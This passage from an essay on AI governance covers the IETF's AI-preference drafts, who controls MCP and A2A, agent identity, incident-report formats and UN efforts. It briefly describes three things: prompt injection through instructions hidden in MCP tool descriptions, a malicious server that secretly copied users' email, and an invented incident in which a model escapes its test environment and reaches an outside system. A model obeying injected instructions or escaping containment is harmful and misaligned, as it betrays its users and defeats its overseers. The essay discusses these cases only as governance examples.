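| A company trains a chatbot on it | No | She can refuse | She can refuse |
| A search engine shows an excerpt and a link | Yes | She can allow it | No setting |
| An AI assistant summarises it | No | No category | No common setting, but Google includes Gemini's grounding |

Cooper, the executive director of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, thought much of the press coverage had missed two points. One was that the proposal had no official status, as it was just one of more than 1,000 individual drafts that people submit to the IETF each year. AIPREF had adopted its own two drafts by rough consensus but had not yet considered Kelley's. Even so, support from the four largest search and AI companies might make it a de facto standard, whatever the IETF decided.

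Cooper also said that the companies had left out the subjects that mattered most by then. The group had nearly agreed on a definition of training and, after a more heated argument, had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. Kelley borrowed the training definition and could have borrowed the search definition too. Google and Microsoft account for almost all of the search market, so their support for a simple way to permit search and refuse training could have been powerful. Meanwhile, the industry's attention had moved from training to the use of web pages in AI answers.

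Kelley's draft reached the group just before the IETF's San Francisco meeting of 14 to 20 November, where AIPREF had sessions booked. By 5 November four people had replied on the mailing list, including Cooper and the co-chair Mark Nottingham. The next day Nottingham circulated a draft agenda and a poll about another meeting in February 2027, according to the list archive (IETF 2026). The chairs were evidently planning to continue the work after San Francisco.

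### Running code or a way around the group

Supporters of the opt-out can argue that it followed the IETF's usual method. After participants had argued about vocabulary for nearly two years, an engineer wrote a simple design that companies were willing to build. The design used the group's definition of training, so the earlier discussion contributed to it. The most important companies committed to the opt-out before its document was finished, whereas most websites adopted HTTPS years after its document was finished.

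But the companies had no running code when they made the announcement, only a promise to honour the signal by 2027. Kelley's draft also didn't resolve the worst of the deadlock. Training was the category closest to agreement, and the bitter dispute over AI answers continued.

The main argument that the companies bypassed the group is that they announced their support on or about the day Kelley submitted the draft, before other participants could object to it or improve it. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had all been active in AIPREF, and Google's Gary Illyes co-wrote the draft that already contained a similar mechanism. Cooper notes that OpenAI had contributed very little, although it said the announcement strengthened its continued participation.

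The companies have also made it harder for the group to choose anything else. It can still adopt Kelley's draft, combine it with its own or reject it. But if it rejects the draft, it may publish a standard that the largest crawlers don't read, after site owners have already changed their files to suit the companies. The group can withhold its endorsement, much as the IETF refused the banks, but that won't change what the companies do with their own software.

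"Bypassed" is a little too strong, because any company may honour a signal that the IETF hasn't approved. Kelley also submitted the design for public discussion, which the companies didn't have to do. Their joint announcement may have eased the collective-action problem, since a developer loses less by giving up training data if its main competitors promise to do the same. But the promise covers only four companies, and there is no audit to check whether they keep it.

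The evidence best supports a narrower conclusion, that the working group clarified what a training preference should mean and the companies decided whether it would have any effect. Browser makers had similar power when they made HTTPS normal, but they used it to pressure website owners for the benefit of visitors. The AI companies were deciding how far to limit themselves, and they chose a limit on training. The cook still has no common way to ask all four companies to keep her recipes out of AI answers. Publishers have also lost some bargaining power, because the companies can now point to an opt-out they already support.

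## Who controls the protocols for AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Companies wrote the standards for AI agents themselves and built products on them before the IETF had begun any work on agents. By contrast, most of the AI companies had spent time in an open working group before they agreed on a training opt-out. An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task in several steps, using other software. An agent protocol is a shared format that agents use to communicate with tools, users or other agents. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024.

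### One tool call

Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant for a morning train from Lyon to Paris, and the railway offers its timetable through MCP. The railway runs an MCP server, a small program that makes tools available to agents. The assistant's software first requests a list of those tools. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the details it needs. The model reads the list, picks a tool called find_trains and fills in the details, and the software sends the server a message. Its main part looks like this:

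```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_trains",
    "arguments": { "from": "Lyon", "to": "Paris", "date": "2026-12-14" }
  }
}
```

The server looks up the trains and returns them in a standard format, and the model writes an answer from them.

Without a shared format, linking 20 assistants to 500 tools might require 10,000 separate connections. With MCP, each assistant and each tool needs to support the format only once, for a total of 520 implementations. A tool's owner gains more from MCP when more assistants support it, and an assistant's maker gains more when more tools do, so this is a coordination problem like the one about data formats.

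In April 2025, Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that connects AI agents to each other. An assistant could use it, for example, to hand a hotel booking to a travel company's agent. According to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026), only five of 22 AI firms use the protocol, which lets agents find each other through published descriptions called Agent Cards.

### From one company to a foundation

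OpenAI began supporting MCP in March 2025, although a competitor had written it. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, and point out that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. The comparison overstates MCP's growth, because a server can be a short program on a machine someone already owns, but the growth was still very fast.

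In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI, Google and other companies. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses open-source projects and gets much of its money from corporate members. OpenAI and the payments company Block also donated projects at the launch. A2A, which the Linux Foundation already housed, joined in August 2026 (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation therefore now houses the leading protocol for connecting agents to tools and a prominent one for connecting them to other agents.

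### Who can decide, and who can remove them

In October 2026 Bucknall and colleagues published what they describe as the first comprehensive analysis of how MCP has been governed since the donation. They compared the foundation's charter, its membership tiers and MCP's public governance documents with the IETF's rules. These documents establish who has the right to decide but not how those people behave, and the researchers do not claim that anyone has abused the authority.

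| | MCP | Agentic AI Foundation | IETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Anyone may contribute | Member organisations, in four tiers; higher tiers cost more | Anyone |
| Who decides | Two lead maintainers have ultimate authority; six core maintainers settle technical direction | A board of nine | Working groups by rough consensus, then the steering group |
| How leaders get their posts | By invitation; the lead role is for project founders | Eight "platinum" companies appoint one director each; the "gold" members share one | A committee drawn by lot selects most of them |
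| Whether participants can remove them | No; lead maintainers serve for life | No | Yes, and most terms last two years |

The eight platinum members are Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The charter caps the tier at eight, so a ninth company can't buy a platinum membership. For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, the platinum members that contributed projects, can each veto changes to the charter, new policies, new projects and any increase in the cap.

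The donation also did not change who controls the protocol. The foundation's board manages the budget and decides which projects to accept, while MCP's maintainers decide what goes into MCP. All the maintainers with real authority work for the eight platinum companies. Some also hold posts at the foundation, including one of the two lead maintainers, who chairs its technical committee, and a core maintainer, who is the committee's co-chair. The committee is therefore unlikely to be much of an outside check.

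Bucknall and colleagues accept that the IETF, which grew up over decades in unusual circumstances, is an odd standard for the Agentic AI Foundation, and they don't want the foundation to copy it. Their better evidence is a comparison with two other funds at the Linux Foundation, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation, which also look after software that large companies depend on. Neither caps its top tier or gives founding contributors a veto of this sort. Either fund would give 30 silver members three board seats, whereas the Agentic AI Foundation gives silver members none. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer with final authority, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. The concentration of power around MCP is therefore unusual even among company-funded foundations.

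The history of the internet is slightly more favorable to MCP, since a small group also designed TCP/IP, long before participants could choose who approved standards. But TCP/IP was still a research project when it was two years old, as MCP is now. MCP is already part of commercial products, and its stewards call it critical infrastructure for AI.

### The case for a small group

Defenders of the arrangement can argue that a project growing this fast needs a few people to keep its design coherent. Those few people could also require a safeguard that an open group might discuss for years. Bucknall and colleagues think it plausible that concentrated power helps, or is even necessary for, MCP's security. There is some evidence that the protocol can change quickly. MCP introduced one method of authorisation in March 2025 and moved towards a replacement that November, while the IETF usually takes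 years to publish a document.

They answer that a temporary need calls for temporary rules, and that only the three-year veto has an end date. MCP has since tightened its own rules so that only the two lead maintainers can propose changes to how the project is governed. Any proposal to share their power therefore has to come from them.

MCP's open-source licence offers little reassurance either. Unhappy developers can legally copy the protocol and start a rival version, much as a resolver operator can switch to a rival root, but most of the companies that might back a rival already support MCP through the foundation. People who only use the assistants don't have that option, and they too would be affected if, for instance, the lead maintainers favoured their employers' models or refused a feature that would help a competitor.

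Bucknall and colleagues add that even a secure protocol may lose acceptance if the process behind it seems unaccountable. This argument is weaker, because most people judge an assistant by whether it completes tasks such as finding a train, and they are no more likely to have heard of MCP's maintainers than of ICANN.

### Safeguards left for later

Bucknall and colleagues base their main security argument on the slow spread of encryption and signed routes. They argue that a protection that is easy to include at the start becomes hard to add once thousands of products depend on a design without it. They think MCP may be approaching that point.

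Much of the responsibility now falls on the people who build and use the applications. MCP's specification requires users to understand and consent to any access to their data, but the application's developer has to ensure this. The official server registry has postponed features such as scanning code for malicious behaviour. One unofficial email server worked properly for 15 versions and then began secretly copying users' messages to an outsider.

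Authorisation, the step that decides which programs may use a restricted server, has also caused trouble. MCP's first method let an application register with a server automatically, but many server developers lacked the expertise to implement this safely. In a study that Bucknall and colleagues cite, 96.6% of the tested servers that implemented authorisation had a flaw in it. That figure excludes servers with no authorisation and doesn't measure how often attackers succeed. The registration method was an IETF standard, so an open process does not guarantee that developers will use the result safely. MCP's preferred method is now a different one, but the old one remains as a fallback because removing it would cut off existing products.

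A dispute in April 2026 tested the idea that a small group would impose security from above. OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits start some servers by running a command without checking it, which is dangerous if an attacker can alter the settings. One proposed fix would have allowed only verified servers to start. Anthropic replied that MCP is designed on the assumption that the settings are trustworthy, and that application developers must protect them. The maintainers could have required the fix but didn't. They had a practical reason not to, since every existing server of this type would have failed to start until its author published new documentation for it. But this is the kind of disruption from late changes that the researchers worry about.

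A2A has already placed one such burden on its users. Version 1.0 made changes that affect every program that reads the messages, such as renaming the status "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING", according to the Agentic AI Foundation's developer guide, *A2A v1.0*.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, but they do not claim to have measured one, and they call for studies to check whether one exists. They acknowledge that a better protocol would fix only part of the problem. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description and get the model to follow them, which is more like phishing than a fault in a data format. Companies replace their models every few months, so this weakness could shrink or grow much faster than people's susceptibility to fraud.

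### What the IETF has taken on

The companies still control MCP and A2A. Open bodies are working mostly on related functions, such as identity and authorisation, and the IETF has scaled back its own plans.

Engineers began bringing agent proposals to the IETF in mid-2025. That November, an informal discussion at the IETF meeting in Montreal drew 125 people in person and about as many online. The proposals soon overlapped so much that an IETF request in early 2026 had to list them. At a session that March, participants tried to sort out which ones belonged at the IETF. The Internet Society described the session as an effort to coordinate the proposals. One of the organisers of the Montreal discussion wrote in the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) that standards from a body like the IETF usually spread much further than a single vendor's. MCP, which came from a single vendor, has so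 far been a large exception.

A draft charter from January 2026 proposed a new working group to write a protocol for agent collaboration, probably based on A2A, according to Raggett's message to a W3C mailing list. By July the proposal had narrowed to a layer beneath MCP and A2A, plus a document explaining how the pieces fit together. The new layer would keep track of an interaction that passes through several agents. For example, if a traveller asked for a flight and a hotel, then wanted to cancel only the hotel, the layer would help that instruction reach the right agent without affecting the flight booking.

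The proposal's supporters presented it in Vienna on 23 July, at a session where the IETF counted 368 attendees. The chairs asked for shows of hands, and the results are in the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026).

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
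| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Attendees wanted to form a group, but not for the task proposed. Ted Hardie suggested a narrower one, a way to pass context between parties that don't fully trust each other. Stephen Farrell preferred to wait for someone else to show that agents could pass authorisation along safely. In the last two rows, more than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to build anything, which is less encouraging for a body that values running code.

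One participant asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already handle such interactions at scale, would rebuild their products on a new IETF layer. No answer in the minutes settles this. The presenters worked for Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba, none of them a platinum member of the foundation. Someone from MCP had suggested a change to the draft charter, a sign of willingness to cooperate. But according to the chairs' slides, the IETF could coordinate with MCP and A2A but "cannot direct" them. Before it forms a group, the IETF is supposed to consider whether it can influence the technology, and here that depends on the maintainers of MCP and A2A.

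The session ended without a decision to form the group, and the chairs moved the argument over its scope to a mailing list. The IETF scheduled another exploratory session, called AUDIT, for its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco to discuss whether to start work on auditing. The agenda listed the agent proposal as related work, and its examples included a company setting up cloud services and an audit of audio and text.

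The IETF has made more progress on narrower problems. Its Web Bot Auth group is designing a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites with cryptography (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). A site could then tell a company's real agent from an impostor. MCP also relies on OAuth, an IETF standard, for authorisation. Companies can adopt parts like these without giving up control of their protocols, so the IETF may well influence agents more through them than through a rival to MCP.

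### The US government's initiative

Governments have also started work on agent standards. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It aims to promote trusted use of agents and to secure "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", a goal other countries are unlikely to share. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the initiative's early output is a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents and a request for comments on their security. The ITU and a Chinese government research academy are also developing agent standards.

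NIST is working with the companies' protocols rather than trying to replace them. Bucknall and colleagues think this is realistic, because a slow formal process could lose to faster industry efforts, as OSI lost to TCP/IP. Government agencies could still require the servers they depend on to pass some form of verification, much as the federal order helped spread HTTPS. The companies that make the assistants could add warnings about unverified servers, as browser makers did for unencrypted pages. Either step would first need an agreed specification for verification, which MCP doesn't yet have for many of the most important protections.

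## Which AI tasks consensus bodies could coordinate

Verifying MCP servers is one of several AI tasks that might suit a body like the IETF. People have proposed others since at least 2020, and they disagree about which internet governance arrangements to borrow.

### Central agency, IETF or neither

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether one international organisation should handle AI or many bodies should share the work. They drew six considerations from treaties on subjects such as trade, the environment and weapons.

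A central institution can have more political power and be more efficient than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so influential that the drafters of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures that might conflict with its rules. A poor country can also follow one organisation more easily than twenty. However, separate bodies can act faster and set more ambitious rules. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a 26% tariff cut in eight months, while the talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Central bodies also tend to weaken their rules to attract members, as negotiators did when they loosened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join.

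The last two considerations, forum shopping and policy coordination, could favour either structure. With several bodies, a powerful state can choose the weakest, but campaigners can also leave one that is deadlocked. Separate bodies sometimes become coordinated, as happened under various trade treaties before they merged into the WTO, but that took decades.

Cihon and colleagues treat internet governance as a dispersed system and note that the Internet Governance Forum has no mandate to consolidate even principles. They advise watching whether existing AI bodies fill gaps or conflict, because a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation. Their six considerations are useful for choosing a governance structure, but none directly concerns what a company would gain by breaking a rule, so a form for reporting incidents and a limit on powerful models would score much the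 same on several of them.

Vint Cerf and Mallik Tatipamula, an executive at the telecoms company Ericsson, would borrow far more from internet governance. In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, they call for an "IETF for AI" to write the standards that let agents and models from different companies communicate. They also want neutral registries, like ICANN and the regional address registries, for shared resources such as model identifiers and agent IDs.

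A registry of models would help evaluators and regulators in different countries identify which system they are discussing. Without one, they may not know whether they mean the same system, because a company can change a model without changing its name. ICANN used its control over domain names to impose trademark arbitration, but the operator of a model registry could not impose other conditions in this way, because a model works just as well if it isn't listed.

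Cerf and Tatipamula's analogy is weakest on reliability. They want AI to have an equivalent of TCP's method for resending lost data. TCP numbers the data so the receiving computer can detect when a piece is missing, but nothing comparable marks a model's answer as false.

Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher and former internet entrepreneur, doubts that AI can copy ICANN. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, Mok argues that ICANN worked because domain names have to be unique and because it could charge for them, with the fees funding its open meetings as well as its technical work. The internet's founders wanted one internet for the whole world, but few governments want one AI, and many see having their own as a way to protect their languages and independence. Bekele, in the reply about ICANN's arbitration record, took Mok to be recommending ICANN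 as a model. Mok answered that the article had argued the opposite, and that AI should borrow only ICANN's shared power and bottom-up decision-making.

Mok's point about uniqueness is a strong argument against copying ICANN but a weaker one against copying the IETF, whose standards spread without any central list that companies must join. The point about money applies to both, since the IETF's parent, the Internet Society, gets most of its income from .org names. An IETF for AI would need another source of income, most obviously the AI companies.

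### A domain for accountable agents

Esther Dyson's *A critical and timely question* proposes building on ICANN's existing system. Dyson was ICANN's first chair and now advises the Agent Community Foundation, which wants to run a new top-level domain called .agent. She disclosed this role and said it was not for money.

Suppose a travel company registers a .agent name for the AI agent that books its customers' hotels. The registry's rules would require an identifiable person or organisation to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does under that name. A hotel could check the name before accepting a booking and would have someone to pursue if the agent cheated. Dyson would also require liability insurance, because an insurer with money at risk has a reason to examine the agent carefully.

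According to *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (Nemethi, 2026), the foundation's supporters began organising in January 2025 and had nearly 30,000 members when they applied for .agent on 12 August 2026. Some of the application's answers are proposed contract terms, so ICANN could hold the registry to them. The responsible party's identity could stay private until someone had a genuine need to know it.

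The foundation has many competitors for .agent. CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs* counted 13 applicants in October 2026, including OpenAI, Meta and a Google subsidiary. ICANN lets a community applicant ask an independent panel for priority over the others, and winning it would spare the foundation an auction it can't afford. If the foundation doesn't get priority, a company that makes agents could set the rules for the domain.

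Even if the foundation wins, a fraudster's agent could use a .com name or none at all. The registry would have real influence only if banks, shops and hotels began to refuse agents without a .agent name. Dyson's plan would mainly help honest companies prove that they are honest, but it is still worth trying because it is voluntary and its failure would do little damage.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call and its critic

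The leaders who signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September 2026 wanted stronger obligations than a voluntary registry can create. The text published by the President of Finland contains three demands. Companies should accept mandatory testing before release by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. Governments should develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models pass certain capability levels. The first 22 signatories included the leaders of Germany, Kenya and Singapore, but nobody from the United States or China.

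Komaitis agrees with the demands for testing and reporting but has doubts about the institution. Governments now depend on AI companies for much of the evidence they need to regulate those companies. Komaitis would therefore build up national and regional evaluation institutes and connect them through common methods, without a central overseer, as FIRST connects incident-response teams. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a risk in a local language or a public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

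Both proposals include common standards, shared incident reports and wider expertise. They differ on who would verify compliance and who would call states together in an emergency.

The comparison with FIRST is helpful but incomplete, because a response team could usually examine its own network, while an evaluation institute has to ask the developer for access unless the model's weights are public. Komaitis lists controlled access among the things the institutes would need, but if a company refuses, a network of 20 institutes has no more right to insist than a single institute does. A government would have to make access a condition of doing business, so the network needs some public authority behind it even if no central body runs it.

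### Four tasks compared

Whether a consensus body could coordinate an AI task depends on what participants gain by using the same rule, whether they can undo a mistake, and who would implement the rule.

| Task | Do participants gain by matching? | Can they undo a mistake? | Who would implement it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods of evaluation | Evaluators do; a developer may prefer the test that flatters its model | Usually, by testing again, but not if a wrong result led to a harmful release | Evaluation institutes, and developers who give them access |
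| Formats for incident reports | Yes for the format, less so for filing honest reports | They can revise the format but may never recover an unreported incident | Developers and government offices |
| Agent identity | Honest parties do; impostors gain by avoiding checks | Yes at first, then slowly once many products depend on the design | Agent makers, websites and payment companies |
| Content provenance | Toolmakers and platforms do; forgers gain by removing the record | They can revise the format but not recall a fake that has spread | Camera and software makers, AI companies and platforms |

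Evaluation results are hard to compare without common methods. Suppose two institutes test the same model on the same hacking task, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success. The first institute allows one attempt and reports a success rate of 20%. The second allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, its success rate is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A minister who reads both reports might think the institutes tested different models.

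A consensus body could easily require every test report to state the number of attempts, the tools available and whether the safeguards were on. It should be more cautious about choosing one official test, because developers would train for it and every institute would miss the same problems. Standardizing the reports while letting the tests vary would keep the advantage that Komaitis sees in local expertise.

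Such records already have some political support. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to create a public repository and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, which they still have to agree on.

Agent identity needs both technical and legal rules. Engineers can settle how an agent proves that it holds a certain key, and the IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working on something close to this. But proving that an agent holds a key doesn't establish who is legally responsible for the agent, and a consensus body can do much less to settle that question unless it controls something the agent's owner needs.

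Content provenance is information about where a picture, recording or text came from and how it was edited. C2PA, an industry specification, attaches a signed record of this information to a file. Camera makers, editing software companies and news sites all benefit if they can read one another's records. But people can remove the record, often by taking a screenshot, and many genuine pictures never had one, so a missing record proves very little. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act requires machine-readable labels on AI-generated content. The law gives companies a reason to attach labels, and they also benefit from agreeing on one format.

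### An incident report, from draft to use

Incident reports combine an easy agreement on format with a harder one on conduct. The following case is invented. Evaluators in London, Nairobi and Singapore compare a year of records and find that they can't combine them. One office calls a model's escape from a test environment a "near miss", another calls it "severe", and the third has no category for it. They write a draft format and post it for anyone to criticise. A completed report might look like this:

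```
{
  "format_version": "1",
  "model": "ExampleModel-4.1",
  "setting": "internal test",
  "event": "unauthorised access to an outside system",
  "harm_to_outsiders": "none found",
  "severity": 3,
  "stopped_by": "human operator",
  "noticed_on": "2027-03-02"
}
```

Laboratories, government offices and independent researchers join a working group. A laboratory raises the first serious objection, that a public description of the model's method would show criminals how to repeat the attack. The others agree, and the group divides the report into public and confidential parts and decides which fields belong in each. Rough consensus handles this kind of argument well because the objection is about a fact and everyone can accept the remedy.

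The group then tests the format on 20 old cases, much as IETF engineers test a protocol by writing running code. Two teams classify the cases separately and assign the same severity to only 12. They discover that one team was scoring the harm that occurred and the other the harm that could have occurred. The group makes these two separate fields, and in a second trial with new cases the teams agree on 18 of 20.

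A second laboratory raises a harder objection. It wants "incident" to cover only events that harmed someone outside the company. Of its 40 events last year, two harmed outsiders, eight reached an outside system without causing harm, and 30 stayed inside the test environment. The laboratory would file two reports under its own definition, ten if the definition included every event that reached an outside system, and 40 if it included all events.

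The laboratory argues that 30 trivial reports would make the serious ones harder to notice. The objection is fair, so the group lets companies report contained events as a yearly total. The laboratory still objects, but the chair could now find rough consensus. If the group had needed unanimity, one company could have kept near misses out of the format.

A better tactic for the laboratory is to propose that reporting near misses be optional, which a tired group might accept as a compromise. Suppose two laboratories each have 40 events, two of which caused harm. If one reports all 40 and the other reports only the two, the first appears to have 20 times as many incidents, so it has a good reason to stop reporting near misses. Making the field optional therefore turns part of a coordination problem into a collective-action problem.

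Companies could also weaken the format by arguing over one definition for months, or by announcing a simpler form of their own before the group has finished, as they did in the dispute over AI training preferences. Because companies hold the logs, they may be the only ones who know that a contained event took place, so the Paris signatories' promise of safe channels for whistleblowers matters here.

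Once the format is published, each laboratory can save work by sending one form to several governments. Governments can pool the reports and may notice, for example, that three companies had trouble with the same tool in the same month. Those benefits are probably enough to spread the format, but they won't make a company report something embarrassing that nobody else has noticed. A government has to decide who must report, how soon, and what happens to those who don't. The group should test and settle its definitions before any law refers to them.

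The Paris signatories agreed to less on incidents than on evaluations. They recognised the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration lacked means of enforcement.

### Which procedures would transfer

An AI body could copy only some of the procedures used in internet governance. Open participation is easy to allow and would have helped the hypothetical group, since outsiders had no reason to hide near misses. But details of how a model might help someone make a weapon can't go on a public mailing list, so the body could develop its report formats publicly and restrict who sees the most dangerous reports. It would also have to pay some people to attend. Otherwise, most of those who stayed to the end would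 work for the AI companies.

Narrow mandates make it easier for rivals to cooperate, because a company can accept a report format without accepting a regulator. But they also leave difficult questions to other bodies, which may never answer them. For example, the IETF's group on AI preferences could not consider enforcement.

Publishing objections and replies is probably the most useful practice to copy. A laboratory that wanted a definition limited to harm, for example, would have to defend it where journalists and legislators could read the argument. A ministry or treaty body could also publish objections and replies, whether or not it decides by consensus. Some objections would have to stay confidential for security reasons, and companies would be tempted to claim that exception too broadly.

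Choosing leaders through a committee drawn by lot needs more adjustment. The IETF's limit of two nominating-committee seats per employer works when many companies with different interests take part. If three AI laboratories supplied most of the volunteers, they could hold six of the ten seats and vote together whenever their interests aligned. An AI body would need to limit the seats held by developers as a group. A right to recall leaders is easier to transfer and would improve on MCP's arrangement, in which lead maintainers serve for life.

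The US government's conditional withdrawal from ICANN is the hardest part of the precedent to repeat, because the government held a contract that ICANN needed. A government could do something similar for AI, but it could safely withdraw only from tasks that others would continue without it. For example, it could pay for a registry of model identifiers until laboratories and regulators relied on it, then hand the registry to its users, who would keep it accurate for their own convenience. Incident reporting is less suitable, because companies would have less reason to file reports after the government left.

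### What the UN's Global Dialogue borrowed

The UN has already borrowed some practices from internet governance for AI. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance so that governments and others could discuss cooperation and share lessons, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, it drew more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society, universities and the technical community.

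The closest precedent for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the Internet Governance Forum, whose discussions are also non-binding. The Dialogue's organisers consulted widely beforehand, in public sessions and in writing, and asked how the Dialogue should work and what it could add to existing efforts. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the most of any group. That is a better start than the first AI safety summits, where, as Pielemeier and colleagues recall, rich governments and technology companies dominated.

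Unlike the IETF, the organisers restricted participation. They held some of the consultations with member states in private, and Richardson's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* describes the Geneva meeting as open only to delegates whom the organisers had reviewed in advance. The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of what they saw as emerging agreement, rather than having participants work through objections to a common text as the IETF does.

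UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs found agreement on AI's promise, on the gaps between countries, on human rights, and on the need for governments, companies and others to work together. This shows the limits of consensus, because a laboratory could endorse all four points without changing anything it does. Aneja and Gupta think the Dialogue should move towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits, but the UN has no authority to impose these through the Dialogue.

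The UN Global Dialogue's link with the Internet Governance Forum was still tentative after the Dialogue's first session. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* encourages the co-chairs to attend the forum and consult more people there before the second session, in New York in May 2027.

According to DENIC, the US government rejects the Dialogue, so the country with many of the leading laboratories is left out. China has set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, whose founding treaty gives non-state bodies no role. The organisation had 38 member countries by the end of August 2026. Many governments evidently don't regard the multistakeholder model as the natural choice for AI.

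### ICANN and Ostrom's principles

Admirers of ICANN sometimes defend it by citing Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who showed that fishers, farmers and herders often manage limited shared resources without private ownership or state control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to have. If ICANN had them too, it would be an example of global self-government that the governance of AI might follow.

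| Ostrom's principle | How ICANN compares |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and its users | Contracts identify each registrant, but in 2000 nobody could say who belonged to the electorate |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Good for country domains, weaker for .com, where one set of rules applies worldwide |
| Users can help change the rules | They may, but very few people who hold domain names do |
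| Monitors answer to the users | A customer committee monitors the IANA work, while ICANN's own staff monitor registries and registrars |
| Penalties start small and increase | Registrars get warnings first, but a registrant who loses a trademark case usually loses the name |
| Quick and cheap settlement of disputes | Good for trademark owners, poor for anyone who challenges the board |
| Governments accept the users' right to organise | Mostly, although California's attorney general put pressure on ICANN over .org |
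| Smaller bodies work within larger ones | Good, through regional address registries and country domains |

ICANN fits the last two principles fairly well and the ones about ordinary users badly. It also manages a different kind of resource. Ostrom studied resources such as fish and irrigation water, which are hard to keep people from using and which shrink for everyone else when one person uses them. New domain names are practically unlimited, and a registry can easily refuse to supply one. The older internet addresses are scarce, so the regional registries are a closer match than ICANN.

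The claim is therefore only partly right. Cihon and colleagues take a more modest idea from Ostrom's later work, that many decision-making centres can try different policies and learn from one another. That idea suits Komaitis's network of evaluation institutes, whether or not ICANN resembles the fishing villages Ostrom studied.

Ostrom's principles are still relevant to AI because the villages she studied also had collective-action problems. Each farmer gained by taking extra water, and the arrangement lasted because the others noticed and penalised the offender. Monitoring took almost no extra effort, since many farmers could watch the canal while waiting for their own turn. But an AI company's rivals can't see what it trains or tests inside its own data centres, and a government can't either without access.

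## Why consensus bodies may fail to restrain dangerous AI

AI laboratories differ from Ostrom's farmers in how easily they can hide what they do. A laboratory that breaks an agreed limit may also gain far more than a farmer who takes extra water. This matters most for rules that are expensive to follow, such as delaying a release, letting outsiders test a model, or stopping a training run. Critics doubt that consensus bodies can get companies to follow such rules. They point to the companies' incentives and to the bodies' lack of leverage, reliance on trial and error, slowness and openness. Each criticism has a reasonable reply, and events in the United States in 2026 help to test them.

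### Two laboratories and a three-month delay

Suppose two laboratories have each finished a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Both belong to a working group that recommends three months of extra tests before anyone releases such a model. If they face the same payoffs as the two firms with a risky product, each laboratory earns more by releasing immediately, even if it sincerely argued for the delay.

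Anthropic wrote on 4 June 2026 that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI, and acknowledged that competition made this hard. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), from Milton Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, argues in response that a moratorium would need every government and every computer company to take part. It says that the United States, China, Russia and others would not trust one another enough to stop or to let foreigners inspect their systems, and that nobody could punish a powerful country even if inspectors caught it cheating. Anthropic had promised research on verification, but the group had learned from its own attempt to promote a neutral body for tracing cyberattacks that the hard part was getting rivals to commit.

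A short delay doesn't require every laboratory to participate. If the best laboratory outside an agreement is six months behind, those inside can wait three months and still be ahead. But they can't safely wait much longer than six months.

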